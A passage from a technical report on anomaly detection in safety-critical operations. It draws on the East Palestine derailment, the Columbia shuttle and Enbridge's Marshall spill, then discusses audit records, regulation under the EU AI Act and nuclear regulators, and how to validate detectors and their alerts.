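Noticing the warning might not have been enough. The procedure required the analyst to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but it set no deadline and did not require anyone to stop the train. If the analyst failed to respond, the warning did not go to anyone else. A different warning, for a bearing that had grown hotter over several detectors, did require an inspection. The procedure was therefore stricter for a bearing that heated slowly than for one that heated quickly, even though fast heating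 left less time to act. The Federal Railroad Administration concluded that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed to the accident.

The crew's own alarm came at 8:53 p.m., about a minute before the derailment. The engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal.

### Could a trend have warned earlier?

A better trend rule would probably not have given a warning before Salem. The ninth reading was 38 degrees, close to the average of 36 for the first nine, which had a standard deviation of 9. The bearing warmed by 22 degrees between the second Cleveland detector and Rootstown, but that only returned it to its temperature earlier in the afternoon. The two lowest readings came at the two slowest speeds, so a learned detector that allowed for speed would have been even less likely to flag the later rise as a fault.

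The reading at Salem was more than seven standard deviations above the earlier average, so either a learned detector or the existing rule could pick it out. But the reading understated the danger. A security camera filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as the train passed. Fortune (2024) explains that heat from a burning bearing can take time to reach the outside, where a detector can measure it. No model can recover information that its sensor has not yet received. Acoustic detectors, which pick up the sound of damaged bearings, might provide earlier evidence, but American railroads have them in only a few places.

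A rule that stopped the train after any jump of 50 degrees between detectors would have caught this bearing at Salem. It would also stop some healthy trains. This train had 149 cars, and freight cars normally have eight wheel bearings each, which makes 1,192 bearings. Eleven detectors allow ten comparisons per bearing, or about 11,900 per journey. If a railroad ran 500 such trains a day, the number of false stops would be:

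| False jumps per comparison | False stops per train | False stops per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8 journeys | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 84 journeys | 6 |

Sixty stops a day would seriously disrupt a railroad, but six might be acceptable. Norfolk Southern could estimate the real rate from its records by counting past jumps of this size and checking how many of the bearings turned out to be damaged. The Federal Railroad Administration's report doesn't include those numbers.

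After the accident, the six largest railroads promised to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170 degrees above the air temperature. Fortune notes that neither measure seems likely to have prevented this derailment. The reading at Salem was far below the 170-degree threshold, and the detectors on this stretch were already less than 15 miles apart on average.

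A maximum spacing of 15 miles might have helped more. Salem and East Palestine are 19 miles apart, so the railroad would have needed another detector near New Waterford, where a second camera filmed the bearing glowing at 8:46 p.m. If the temperature rose steadily after Salem, that detector would have read about 230 degrees and warned the crew directly eight minutes before the derailment, which would probably have given them enough time to stop the train.

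More detectors help only if they work and someone responds correctly. In its investigation of another Norfolk Southern derailment, near New Castle, Pennsylvania, the NTSB found a miswired detector as well as problems with the crew's performance and the desk's procedures.

### Columbia's wing temperatures

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing and broke the heat protection on the leading edge. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. Mission controllers saw the first sign of damage in the shuttle's data, a slight rise in the temperature of a brake line, only about seven minutes before the shuttle was lost.

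Iverson, at NASA's Ames Research Center, later ran a learned detector over the launch data (*Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, 2005). The detector groups normal readings into boxes, each of which gives an allowed range for every measurement. A new set of readings counts as normal if all of them fall within the ranges of the same box. Otherwise, its anomaly score rises with its distance from the nearest box.

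Iverson built the boxes from ten earlier Columbia flights, using four temperature sensors in each wing. Because the weather differed between launches, he expressed three of the temperatures relative to the fourth, which was measured near a landing-gear wheel. The scores for both wings stayed fairly low until shortly after the foam strike. The left wing's score then climbed to nearly three times the right wing's.

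The fixed limits did not cover this condition. The wing temperatures had not set off any alarm in mission control, but their combination was unlike anything in the earlier flights. Comparison with the right wing, which flew through the same air at the same time, makes the weather or a fault in the general data feed an unlikely explanation.

Hindsight still made detection much easier. Iverson knew which flight to examine, which wing was damaged and when. A detector running during the mission would have had to monitor many other systems, any of which could have produced false alerts. The result also depends heavily on one sensor in each wing. If the left wheel sensor had drifted, all three relative temperatures would have changed even if the rest of the wing was normal.

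Ten flights are also too few to establish a false-alert rate. Even if none had produced an alert, the true rate could be as high as one flight in four, at 95% confidence. Iverson's method sets a caution level that about 4% of normal readings should exceed. At four readings a second, about 72 normal readings should exceed it in the seven and a half minutes he plotted. A lasting rise like the left wing's is stronger evidence than scattered readings above the caution level, but controllers would have needed a rule for telling the two apart.

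Iverson converts the distance into a score from 0 to 100 and describes it as the likelihood of an anomaly, but like other anomaly scores, it is not the probability of a real problem. NASA could find out how unusual the left wing's score was by scoring many more flights and asking analysts to pick out the damaged one without knowing which it was.

An alert during the launch would also have reached an organisation that already had a warning. According to the accident board's report, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, NASA's photo analysts had never seen such a large piece of debris hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. They asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but NASA never obtained any. CBS News reports that the day before re-entry, flight director LeRoy Cain said engineers had studied the strike and "we have no concerns whatsoever".

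Unusual temperatures in the same wing would have been a second, largely independent reason to take the pictures, and might have changed the decision. But managers could also have blamed the sensors, just as Enbridge's regional manager suspected the instruments at Marshall.

### The same warnings on uneventful days

Investigators study these warnings because an accident followed, which makes the warnings look more reliable than they were. During the first restart, Enbridge's night operator remarked that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". A reader who knows about the rupture sees a missed chance, but nobody would have kept the remark if the line had refilled normally.

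Enbridge's leak-detection analysts received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. One analyst estimated that column separation caused three in five of these calls. If so, staff accepted this explanation hundreds of times a year, and it may have been right nearly every time. The NTSB report doesn't give the number of times staff exceeded the ten-minute limit without finding a leak, so readers can't tell how much more dangerous those occasions were than others.

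In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, the pipeline safety expert Richard Kuprewicz estimates that 99 in 100 leak-detection alarms are false, which may explain why the staff expected a harmless cause. Even at that rate, ignoring the alarms does not make sense. Enbridge's cleanup costs had passed $767 million by 2012. If every true alarm could prevent a loss of that size, responding to all 100 would be worthwhile as long as each false one cost less than about $7.7 million. Most leaks are much smaller than Marshall's, so the real break-even figure is lower, but sending someone to look costs very little in comparison.

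Companies could collect the missing evidence from routine operations. Enbridge could review every alarm that staff had attributed to column separation, noting how long staff kept pumping, whether anyone checked for a leak and what they found. Those records would show how often the attribution was right, and whether it was wrong more often where the ground was low or when the pressure failed to rise.

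## What standards and regulators require for audit

Investigators could reconstruct the Marshall and East Palestine accidents almost minute by minute, partly because the alarms had fixed meanings. Anyone can check the recorded bearing temperatures against Norfolk Southern's 200-degree limit, for example. A learned detector's alert depends on a model that engineers may have replaced several times before an investigation begins. Regulators want such systems to produce traceable records, but they mostly let sites decide what to keep.

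### The minimum record of an alert

For a fixed alarm, the control system logs the tag (the instrument's identifying name), the setpoint, and the times when the alarm started, cleared and was acknowledged. A change record shows who last altered the setpoint and why. An investigator can compare the setpoint with the level readings and quickly tell whether the tank's 19.5-metre alarm should have sounded.

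To check the alert about the stuck gauge in the same way, the investigator needs more:

| Record | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| Model version, with its fitted values and software | Whether the same readings give the same score |
| Training and calibration periods, with any exclusions | Whether the model had learned the fault as normal |
| Input window exactly as the model received it | Which readings produced the score |
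| Preprocessing, such as scaling, averaging and gap-filling | Whether a spike came from the plant or the software |
| Score, threshold and time | How unusual the moment was, and whether someone had moved the threshold |
| Contributing sensors on the display, and the method that chose them | What the reviewer had to go on |
| Reviewer's name, checks, decision and reason | Whether anyone tested the explanation they accepted |

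The training data belong in the record because they take the place of a written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that data specify the correct behaviour of a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete.

A plant's ordinary data archive may not be good enough for the input window. Many archives save space by storing a reading only when it changes by more than a set amount. This removes small noise, so a healthy sensor can look frozen when someone replays the data. The input window alone may also fail to reproduce an alert from a detector that adds up deviations, because the detector carries a running total from earlier readings. In Bourazas's CUSUM example, the thirteenth batch took the sum to 6.79, over the threshold of 5.597. An investigator who had only that batch and started the sum from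 zero would get 2.65 and conclude that the detector should not have raised an alarm.

Investigators will also want to know why a detector did not raise an alert, so the site should keep every score and its inputs, not just those above the threshold. This takes little storage. The 143 channels of Argonne's sodium loop, read every 30 seconds, produce about 412,000 readings a day, or 1.2 gigabytes a year at eight bytes per reading.

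### How retraining changes an old alert

Suppose the two-sensor detector raises an alert in March, when the sensors read +1.5 and −1.5. With a correlation of 0.9 in the normal data, the squared distance is 45, far above the threshold of 13.8. In June, engineers refit the model to newer data in which the sensors agree less closely, with a correlation of 0.6. In September an investigator runs the March readings through the current model:

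d² = 4.5 / (1 − 0.6) = 11.25

The new model scores the event below the threshold, so the alert seems never to have happened. If someone dismissed that alert in March, the decision now looks better than it was. The new model can also score an old event above the threshold, and a reviewer may then get the blame for missing an alert that the detector in use at the time never raised.

The site has to save the fitted model, not only the training data, because neural-network training usually starts from random numbers and a second run on the same data can give a different network. A detector that retrains every month, like the spacecraft detector described earlier, produces 120 versions in ten years. If it also adjusts its threshold continually, the site has to save the threshold used for each alert.

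The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) warn in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that when a system adapts to new data, earlier confirmation of its performance "can quickly become obsolete". They recommend configuration management, which means controlling and recording each change. When a detector is retrained, the record could list which alerts on past data appear or disappear under the new model.

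### Which sensors drove the score

Most detectors can break a score into contributions from individual sensors. For PCA, a sensor's contribution is usually its squared residual, because the squared residuals add up to the Q score. The sensor with the largest share may be healthy, though reviewers naturally look at it first.

Suppose two temperatures rise and fall together, with the first moving 4 degrees for every 3 degrees the second moves, and the engineers leave the readings in degrees. PCA keeps the direction (0.8, 0.6). The first sensor then fails and reads 10 degrees high, while the second stays at its normal average.

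| | First sensor (faulty) | Second sensor (healthy) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading above average | 10 | 0 |
| Rebuilt by the model | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Residual | 3.6 | −4.8 |
| Share of the score | 36% | 64% |

The model accounts for as much of the fault as it can by estimating a rise in both temperatures. The healthy sensor then reads further below its estimate than the faulty one reads above its own. The same smearing made a working load meter look wrong in the pump example.

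Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the score among the sensors differently. The software starts with every sensor at a reference value, often its normal average. It replaces these values with the actual readings one at a time, records how much each replacement changes the score, and averages each sensor's changes over every possible order. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) uses Shapley values to explain a network that rates the safety level of a design.

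Explanations of an alert can also point to the wrong sensor. Suppose that, in the earlier pair of standardised sensors with a correlation of 0.9, the first freezes at its average, 0, and the vessel warms until the second correctly reads +2.5. Neither fixed alarm sounds, but the squared distance is 32.9 and the detector raises an alert. Replacing the first sensor's average with its actual reading never changes the score, because both are 0, so the explanation attributes the entire score to the healthy sensor.

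An investigator could test each sensor by replacing its reading with the value the other sensor's reading implies. Replacing the first reading with 2.25 cuts the score to 6.25, and replacing the second with 0 cuts it to 0. Both scores are below the threshold, so the data are consistent with a fault in either sensor, and only another measurement can show which one is faulty.

Even an attribution that identifies the right measurement does not identify the cause. In the Curtiss-Wright case, the oil temperature was abnormal, but the cause was a tripped pump. A display should therefore label its list "sensors that drove the score" and leave the cause blank until someone has checked.

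Attributions are more useful for testing a model before deployment. The National Academies committee describes a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. An attribution would show engineers that the model relied on the snow, and they could correct the training data.

### The RegLab exercise

Nuclear regulators have examined this kind of detector through RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers work through a proposed use of new technology together. Its first cycle concerned AI for detecting anomalies in live plant data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants turned a problem statement into a use case, wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and then examined it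 over two workshops. About 30 people attended the Toronto workshop in October 2025 (OECD NEA, *AI in nuclear operations*).

The participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where an AI failure could have serious safety consequences. The agency writes in *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* that AI systems must "show their working" through justifications that people can quantify and audit. Both worked examples above support the participants' conclusion, because the software explained its score correctly and still pointed to a healthy sensor.

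For high-stakes decisions, the participants wanted several independent barriers. Fixed rules or a physics model could corroborate the AI's output, or the AI could serve only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. The participants also suggested independent checks of the data, records of its origin, and tight limits that stop the AI from working outside the conditions in its training data.

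Requiring corroboration reduces false alerts but causes more faults to be missed. Suppose a detector catches 90% of faults and raises three false alerts a day. A physics model independently confirms 80% of real faults and wrongly confirms 1% of false alerts. If the site acts only on confirmed alerts, false alerts fall to about one a month, but detection falls to 72%. The loss could be much greater for unforeseen faults if the second check is a list of rules, since nobody has written a rule for them. A mass balance is a better second check because it can show that a tank's level and flow are inconsistent without anyone naming the fault, although it uses the same instruments and can't identify which is wrong.

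RegLab's case was hypothetical, so its findings indicate what regulators are likely to ask for, but not how well a detector performs. The participants recommended further work on standards for verification, the limits of AI applications, and common formats for record metadata.

### Failure significance and human control

The joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sorts AI systems by how much a failure could affect safety or security and by how much autonomy the AI has. When people can check the output before acting on it, as Duke Energy's analysts do, an error may still cause harm if the check is poor. If there is no time to check, either the AI must work correctly or a more robust system must limit the damage.

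The three regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This holds for unforeseen faults but is too broad for known ones, such as the stuck gauge, which engineers can test artificially. The National Academies committee similarly finds that error estimates for a novelty detector depend on the assumption that future novelties will resemble known ones, which nobody can check before deployment.

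The regulators rely on the design of the whole system. If conventional equipment restricts the AI to safe outputs, an unexpected failure matters less. They also note that a seemingly harmless use can create a hazard. For example, AI that recommends less maintenance on a turbine could lead to more turbine trips, which in turn could cause more reactor trips and more demands on the reactor's protection system.

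### What functional-safety standards allow

Functional safety engineering deals with protective systems that must work when needed. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industry. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4. A protective function that acts only occasionally must fail on fewer than one demand in ten at SIL 1, and on fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

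The standards also cover systematic faults, which come from design mistakes rather than wear. Klüver and colleagues explain that duplicating a design does not protect against these faults, because both copies can fail under the same conditions. If a detector misses one fault in ten, adding a copy with the same inputs does not change that rate, but adding a detector with the same miss rate and independent misses would reduce it to one in a hundred. Designers therefore prefer redundant channels that work in different ways.

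This makes a learned detector easier to justify as a check on a conventional safety function than as the function itself. Klüver and colleagues note that traditional requirements do not permit AI algorithms in safety circuits, but that AI often serves as a diagnostic, runs alongside a conventional function, or helps engineers develop one. On the tank, the detector could check the gauge, while the independent switch would remain responsible for closing the valve and would still work if the detector failed.

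ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, deals specifically with functional safety and AI. As a technical report, it provides information for engineers but contains no requirements. Its intended successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main binding text in this area that regulates AI specifically. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires the company using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

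EU law treats a learned detector as high-risk only in some settings. It can qualify as a safety component in critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this covers utilities that provide electricity, heating, gas or water, as well as road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Chemical plants and fuel depots are not on the list. A detector can also qualify as a safety component of a product that must undergo an outside assessment under EU law, such as a medical device.

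*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) narrowed the meaning of "safety component" and postponed the high-risk duties. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, so a supplier could sell a detector to a water utility as a hazard warning and have high-risk duties, or sell the same software as a way to reduce maintenance costs and perhaps avoid them.

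The supplier could not avoid the requirements for high-risk systems if the detector's failure would endanger people, but it is hard to judge whether it would. The existing alarms remain when the detector stops working, but faults go undetected if staff have stopped making manual checks because they trust it. Sending alerts to a person first does not take the system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines make the intended purpose decisive, whether or not a human is involved.

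Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific items to log for remote biometric identification, including the input data that led to a match and the people who verified it, but it has no such list for safety components. A safety component's log could therefore meet the general requirement and still lack something an investigator needs to reproduce an anomaly score.

Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for a slow fault. The drifting tank gauge took 150 days to become 300 millimetres wrong. If an investigator asked for the logs five weeks after that, those from the first days could already have been deleted.

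EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will move into the Machinery Regulation. The amending law lists the AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over, including those on logging and human oversight by design. It does not list Article 26, so the new machinery rules may not require a factory using a machine to keep logs or appoint overseers.

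Detectors already on the market may also avoid the new obligations for years. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that units of an existing type and model can stay on sale without meeting them until the design changes significantly. A supplier would probably argue that a routine refit does not change the design, even though it can change which alerts appear.

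### Which documents are binding

| Document | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Binding | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, regulated products | Binding | High-risk duties from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding | General rules from 20 January 2027, AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Binding only where a law, permit or contract adopts them | In use |
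| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative | Published in 2024 |
| Joint paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC | Neither requirement nor guidance | Published in 2024 |
| National Academies report | Expert advice | Published in 2025 |
| RegLab findings | Advice from a joint exercise | Published in 2026 |

The Commission's interpretation of "high-risk" is not binding either. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

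Harmonised standards would give companies a practical way to comply with the EU AI Act, because a system that meets them is presumed to satisfy the requirements they cover. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

### Do learned detectors need their own rules?

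Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) thinks its existing framework can accommodate AI. British law sets goals, and the operator must show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever technology it uses. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how its staff worked through two AI proposals with industry and found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with this framework. Both proposals used models that sort images into known categories, so the exercise did not test a detector for unforeseen faults. ONR acknowledges that there may be no consensus on how to assure AI, and it does not present the findings as a formal regulatory position.

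The case for new guidance is stronger in the United States because reviewers there work from detailed guides. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that a study for the NRC identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps where companies may use AI. The subjects included periodic testing and software for critical applications, and existing AI standards did not readily fill the gaps. Dennis also reports that without guidance, both the applicant and the reviewer struggle to tell whether an application is complete. A research report from Sweden's regulator, SSM (2025), found a lack of guidance on which algorithm to use for which purpose.

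These positions are fairly close, because a legal goal can be sound even when nobody agrees on what evidence would meet it. The NRC's working group ranked both making no changes and writing new regulations among its least preferred options. It favoured guidance, starting with specific uses such as online monitoring.

Existing change-control rules are probably enough for a detector that only sends alerts to analysts and leaves every alarm in place, provided the site keeps the records listed above. A detector that would replace an alarm or trip must pass a demanding test under existing standards, which a detector of unforeseen faults can't do. New guidance would help most with practical questions that didn't arise under the older rules, such as when a refit counts as a new system and how long to keep superseded models.

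The study for the NRC also recommended a pilot programme. If the NRC used the pilot to assess a detector already in service against the existing guides, it could count the questions the guides leave unanswered, which would be better evidence than a list of potential gaps.

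## Validating a detector before use and each alert before escalation

Good records let an investigator reconstruct an alert after an accident, but deciding beforehand whether to trust it takes two kinds of checking. Detector validation shows, before use, that a detector performs well enough for a stated role. Alert validation checks whether a particular alert reflects a real problem that matters. A site needs both because a detector that catches nine faults in ten can still raise hundreds of false alerts for each true one, and a technician who finds a stuck gauge after an alert has confirmed that alert but not how well the detector performs overall.

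### The detector's role and its false-alarm budget

Engineers should first write down which equipment the detector monitors and in which operating regimes, which faults it must catch and how soon, who receives its alerts, and which alarms and trips stay in place. For the fuel tank, the detector could alert the shift engineer within 30 minutes if the level and flow readings disagree during filling, while the high-level alarm and the overflow switch remain. Engineers can use this document to decide what counts as a miss in later tests, but it isn't evidence that the detector works. If the detector is also meant to catch unforeseen faults, they should note in the document that no test can give a miss rate for them.

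The false-alarm budget comes next because it sets the threshold for every later test. Suppose one engineer can spend an hour a day on alerts from 40 tanks, and each alert takes 15 minutes. That allows four alerts a day, or one per tank every ten days. If the detector makes a decision for each tank every 30 seconds, it may raise a false alert only once in 28,800 decisions. Engineers have to derive the threshold from the site's own data, because Blakely found that a detector's alert rate in a simulator does not carry over to a plant. A threshold this strict may miss small faults.

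### Replaying incidents and creating faults

Engineers then replay past incidents through the detector. They should leave each incident out of the training data, freeze the model and threshold before the replay, and feed in only the data that existed at the time. The replay shows whether the detector would have raised an alert, and whether it would have done so before the alarms went off or the staff noticed anything.

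Training a detector on the same incidents used to test it can spoil this test. Parrino and colleagues trained their methods on the first quarter of the Blayais recording, which contained two of the six groups of shutdowns. A detector trained this way may learn to treat clogged filters as normal, and those two groups are not a fair test of it. Most sites also have few incidents to replay. If a detector catches all five of a site's known faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Known faults may also be easier to detect than the rest, because somebody has already noticed them.

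Shi and colleagues developed three checks that engineers can use to find which step failed when the detector misses an incident. Two of them need recordings with the faulty periods marked. Without such recordings, engineers can only check whether the plant's normal reference still fits.

Real faults are scarce, so engineers can test the detector with artificial ones. They can add faults of different sizes to recordings and find the smallest one that the detector catches in time. They can also cause some faults physically, for example by isolating the gauge during a supervised filling. Physical tests include the controllers' response to the fault, which edited recordings leave out.

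Each faulty run should have a fault-free partner under the same conditions. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* provides such partners for most of the faulty runs among its 119 experiments. If a detector raises alerts in 18 of 20 faulty runs but also in 12 of their 20 fault-free partners, it is partly reacting to the operating conditions, so the apparent 90% detection rate overstates how well it detects faults.

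Tests of this kind are already compulsory for hazardous-liquid pipelines in the United States, where PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* requires operators to use an industry standard, API 1130, when they evaluate and test leak-detection software. But tests with artificial faults cover only the faults that someone has thought of.

### Operating regimes and shadow mode

Engineers should report false alerts and detected faults separately for each operating regime, because an average can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose a plant spends 2% of its time starting up, and its detector checks one sample every 30 seconds. The detector wrongly flags 5% of samples during startup and 0.1% at other times. The overall false alert rate is only about 0.2%, but about half of the false alerts come during startup, at about six an hour, when operators have the least time for them.

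Rare regimes are hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, engineers need about 3,000 independent normal samples, none of them flagged. At one sample every 30 seconds, that takes 25 hours of data, or 13 two-hour startups. Engineers need more than this in practice, because samples from the same startup resemble each other. Until a site has the data, it can switch the detector off in that regime or mark its alerts as coming from untested conditions.

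In shadow mode, the detector runs on live data beside the existing alarms, but nobody acts on its output. This shows how many alerts it raises and how it handles late or missing data, problems that engineers may have cleaned out of the recordings. For the tank's budget of one false alert in ten days, 30 days without a false alert would show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it. If the detector raises three false alerts, the trial has to last 78 days to show this. A summer trial also provides little evidence of how the detector will perform in winter.

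Someone outside the shift team should investigate every alert during the trial, since otherwise nobody learns which ones were true. That person also needs permission to warn the shift team if an alert points to immediate danger. Even a year in shadow mode may include only three or four real faults, so it is a much better test of false alerts than of missed faults. It also can't show how operators will respond once they see the alerts.

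### When to withdraw or retrain a detector

The site should set the conditions for withdrawing the detector before it goes live, when nobody has a reason to defend it. One condition could be too many false alerts. The tank's budget allows about three a month. If the site withdrew the detector after any month with five or more, chance alone would cause a withdrawal about twice a year. With a limit of eight, that would happen about once in seven years. Other conditions could be a missed fault that the detector's role covers, a replaced sensor, or a change to the plant.

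A sudden stop in alerts also needs attention, because a detector that has lost its data feed raises no false alerts. The site can inject an artificial fault each week to check that an alert still reaches the right person.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its international partners, lists drift in process models over time among the main risks. In its summary of the guidance, New Zealand's NCSC, a co-author, recommends testing models continuously and covering AI in incident response plans.

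After retraining, engineers should repeat the replays and artificial faults and run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one. They also have to decide which recent data count as normal, and automating that decision is risky. *CALM* (2025) uses a language model to judge each anomaly after waiting for later data. The system leaves out of its training data any anomalies that appear to be one-off events and learns those that appear to be lasting shifts. But a drifting gauge also produces a lasting shift, so someone still has to measure the tank by hand before the detector learns from such data.

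### Checks on a single alert

Once the detector is in service, each alert needs its own checks. Software can do many of them within seconds:

| Check | Question for the tank | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and data health | Is the gauge still sending new, plausible values? | Yes |
| Maintenance or planned change | Does a work permit cover this gauge at this time? | Yes, if the records are digital and up to date |
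| Regime outside the training data | Is the filling rate or temperature outside the range in the training data? | Yes |
| Persistence | Is the mismatch still there, or growing, after five minutes? | Yes |
| Independent measurement or physics model | Does a second gauge agree with the first? | Partly, because some measurements need a technician |
| Possible consequence | What is the worst explanation, and how soon could it do harm? | Partly, because software can look up only known hazards |

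Someone should first roughly estimate the consequence, because that determines how long the other checks can take. When the tank's gauge stuck at 14.0 metres, the fuel was about nine hours from reaching the overflow switch, which would leave plenty of time to send a technician. But a leak could cause the same mismatch, and in that case fuel would already be on the ground. The deadline for the checks should therefore depend on the worst plausible explanation rather than the most likely one.

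An alert that fails the sensor check can still point to a hazard. For *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues interviewed analysts in the Swedish process industry, where fewer than 20% of the alarms from machine-monitoring systems are considered informative. The analysts particularly wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors. Such alarms are a nuisance to someone looking for worn bearings, but a broken gauge on the tank is dangerous because the high-level alarm depends on it. Software should send alerts that fail the sensor check to an instrument technician instead of closing them.

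Maintenance work explains an alert only if it would produce that particular reading. Painting a tank, for example, does not explain why its level has stopped rising. If the plant is operating outside the conditions in the training data, the anomaly score no longer shows whether anything is wrong, so someone has to check the equipment another way. Waiting to see whether an alert persists filters out brief glitches but delays the response, so the wait should be short when the worst explanation would require urgent action.

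### Separating hazards from harmless anomalies

The consequence is the hardest of these checks to automate, because an anomaly score contains no information about harm. Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen (2023), in *A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk-Informed Anomaly Detection*, propose taking that information from a risk analysis. Their framework has three steps:

- Characterise the warning: list what can go wrong in this operation and under these conditions.
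- Analyse it: describe how each hazard shows up in the measurements, and how likely and how frequent it is.
- Prioritise it: use the severity of the consequences to decide whether to respond.

The system compares each anomaly with this list and sorts it into a true alarm, a false alarm, or something uncertain or new. If it can't classify an anomaly, a person takes over. On the tank, a level reading that stays flat while fuel flows in would match the entry for a stuck gauge, which would get a high priority because it could lead to an overflow.

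Spahic and colleagues ran an isolation forest on 2,584 records from a coal mine, each covering an eight-hour shift, and it marked 259 of them as anomalies. They compared these anomalies with three established methods of rating rock-burst danger, two of which use sounds picked up by geophones (microphones in the rock).

| Rating method | Shifts rated hazardous | Anomalies rated hazardous | Hazardous shifts the detector marked |
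|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 35% | 159 of 259 (61%) | 18% |
| Acoustic | 39% | 108 of 259 (42%) | 11% |
| Acoustic, most active geophone only | 9% | 32 of 259 (12%) | 13% |

A detector that marked 259 shifts at random would find about 10% of the hazardous ones, and the isolation forest did hardly better by the two acoustic ratings. The three ratings disagree so much that the detector looks useful by one and almost worthless by another. A site that uses a hazard rating to sort its alerts needs evidence that the rating is right. The mine's data also record whether a strong tremor followed in the next shift, which would have been a more direct test.

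The case study therefore shows why anomalies need sorting, but not how well the framework sorts them. The seismic rating classed 100 of the anomalies as harmless, but some could have been early signs of a danger it doesn't cover. An unforeseen fault will not match any entry in a list of known hazards, so a person must review anomalies in the "uncertain or new" category. If software closes every anomaly that doesn't match the list, the site will escalate only known hazards, as it would with fixed rules.

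### How much one more check adds

Bayes' rule shows how far a check should change anyone's mind:

odds after the check = odds before × (chance of passing if the fault is real / chance of passing if it is not)

Earlier, an alert from a typical plant detector had a 0.3% chance of being real. Suppose an independent check confirms 90% of real faults and wrongly confirms 9% of false alerts, so an alert is ten times likelier to pass if the fault is real. Of 1,000 alerts, three are real and 997 are false. On average, 2.7 real ones and about 90 false ones pass, so the chance that an alert is real rises to 2.9%. Further checks of the same quality have a larger effect, provided each one is independent of the others:

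| Checks passed | Chance that the alert is real | Share of real faults that pass every check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 23% | 81% |
| 3 | 75% | 73% |

A site that required every alert to pass all three checks would dismiss more than a quarter of the real faults that the detector found. It could instead combine the evidence from the checks, so that one failed check lowers the odds that the fault is real but isn't enough to dismiss the alert.

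A second model trained on the same data can be a weak check because it may share the first one's mistakes. For example, a cold night that was missing from the training data will look odd to both. If their mistakes were independent, agreement from a second model that flags 90% of faulty moments and only 0.1% of normal ones would raise the chance that an alert is real from 0.3% to 73%. But if the second model agrees with 95% of the first one's true alerts and 80% of its false ones, its agreement raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2, and the chance goes from 0.3% to 0.36%.

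This happened with the Blayais recording, where many of the 29 methods flagged the same two planned shutdowns. Parrino and colleagues also found that averaging the scores of all 29 did better than most of the single methods. Averaging can reduce errors that differ between models, but it can't remove the ones they share. A site can measure this overlap in shadow mode by counting how many of the first model's false alerts the second one repeats.

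A mass balance on the tank has the same weakness, because it uses the same two instruments as the detector. A technician's tape measurement adds much more evidence because it doesn't depend on those instruments.

### Easy explanations, missing labels and suppressed alerts

A reviewer who looks for an innocent explanation will usually find one, as Enbridge's analyst did at Marshall. If a reviewer can explain away 95% of false alerts but also 90% of real ones, a dismissal lowers the chance that an alert is real only from 0.3% to 0.28%. An explanation is useful only if it predicts something that would not happen if the fault were real. For example, if the reviewer thinks the tank's flow meter reads high, a hand measurement should agree with the gauge. The reviewer should write down the prediction and a deadline for testing it.

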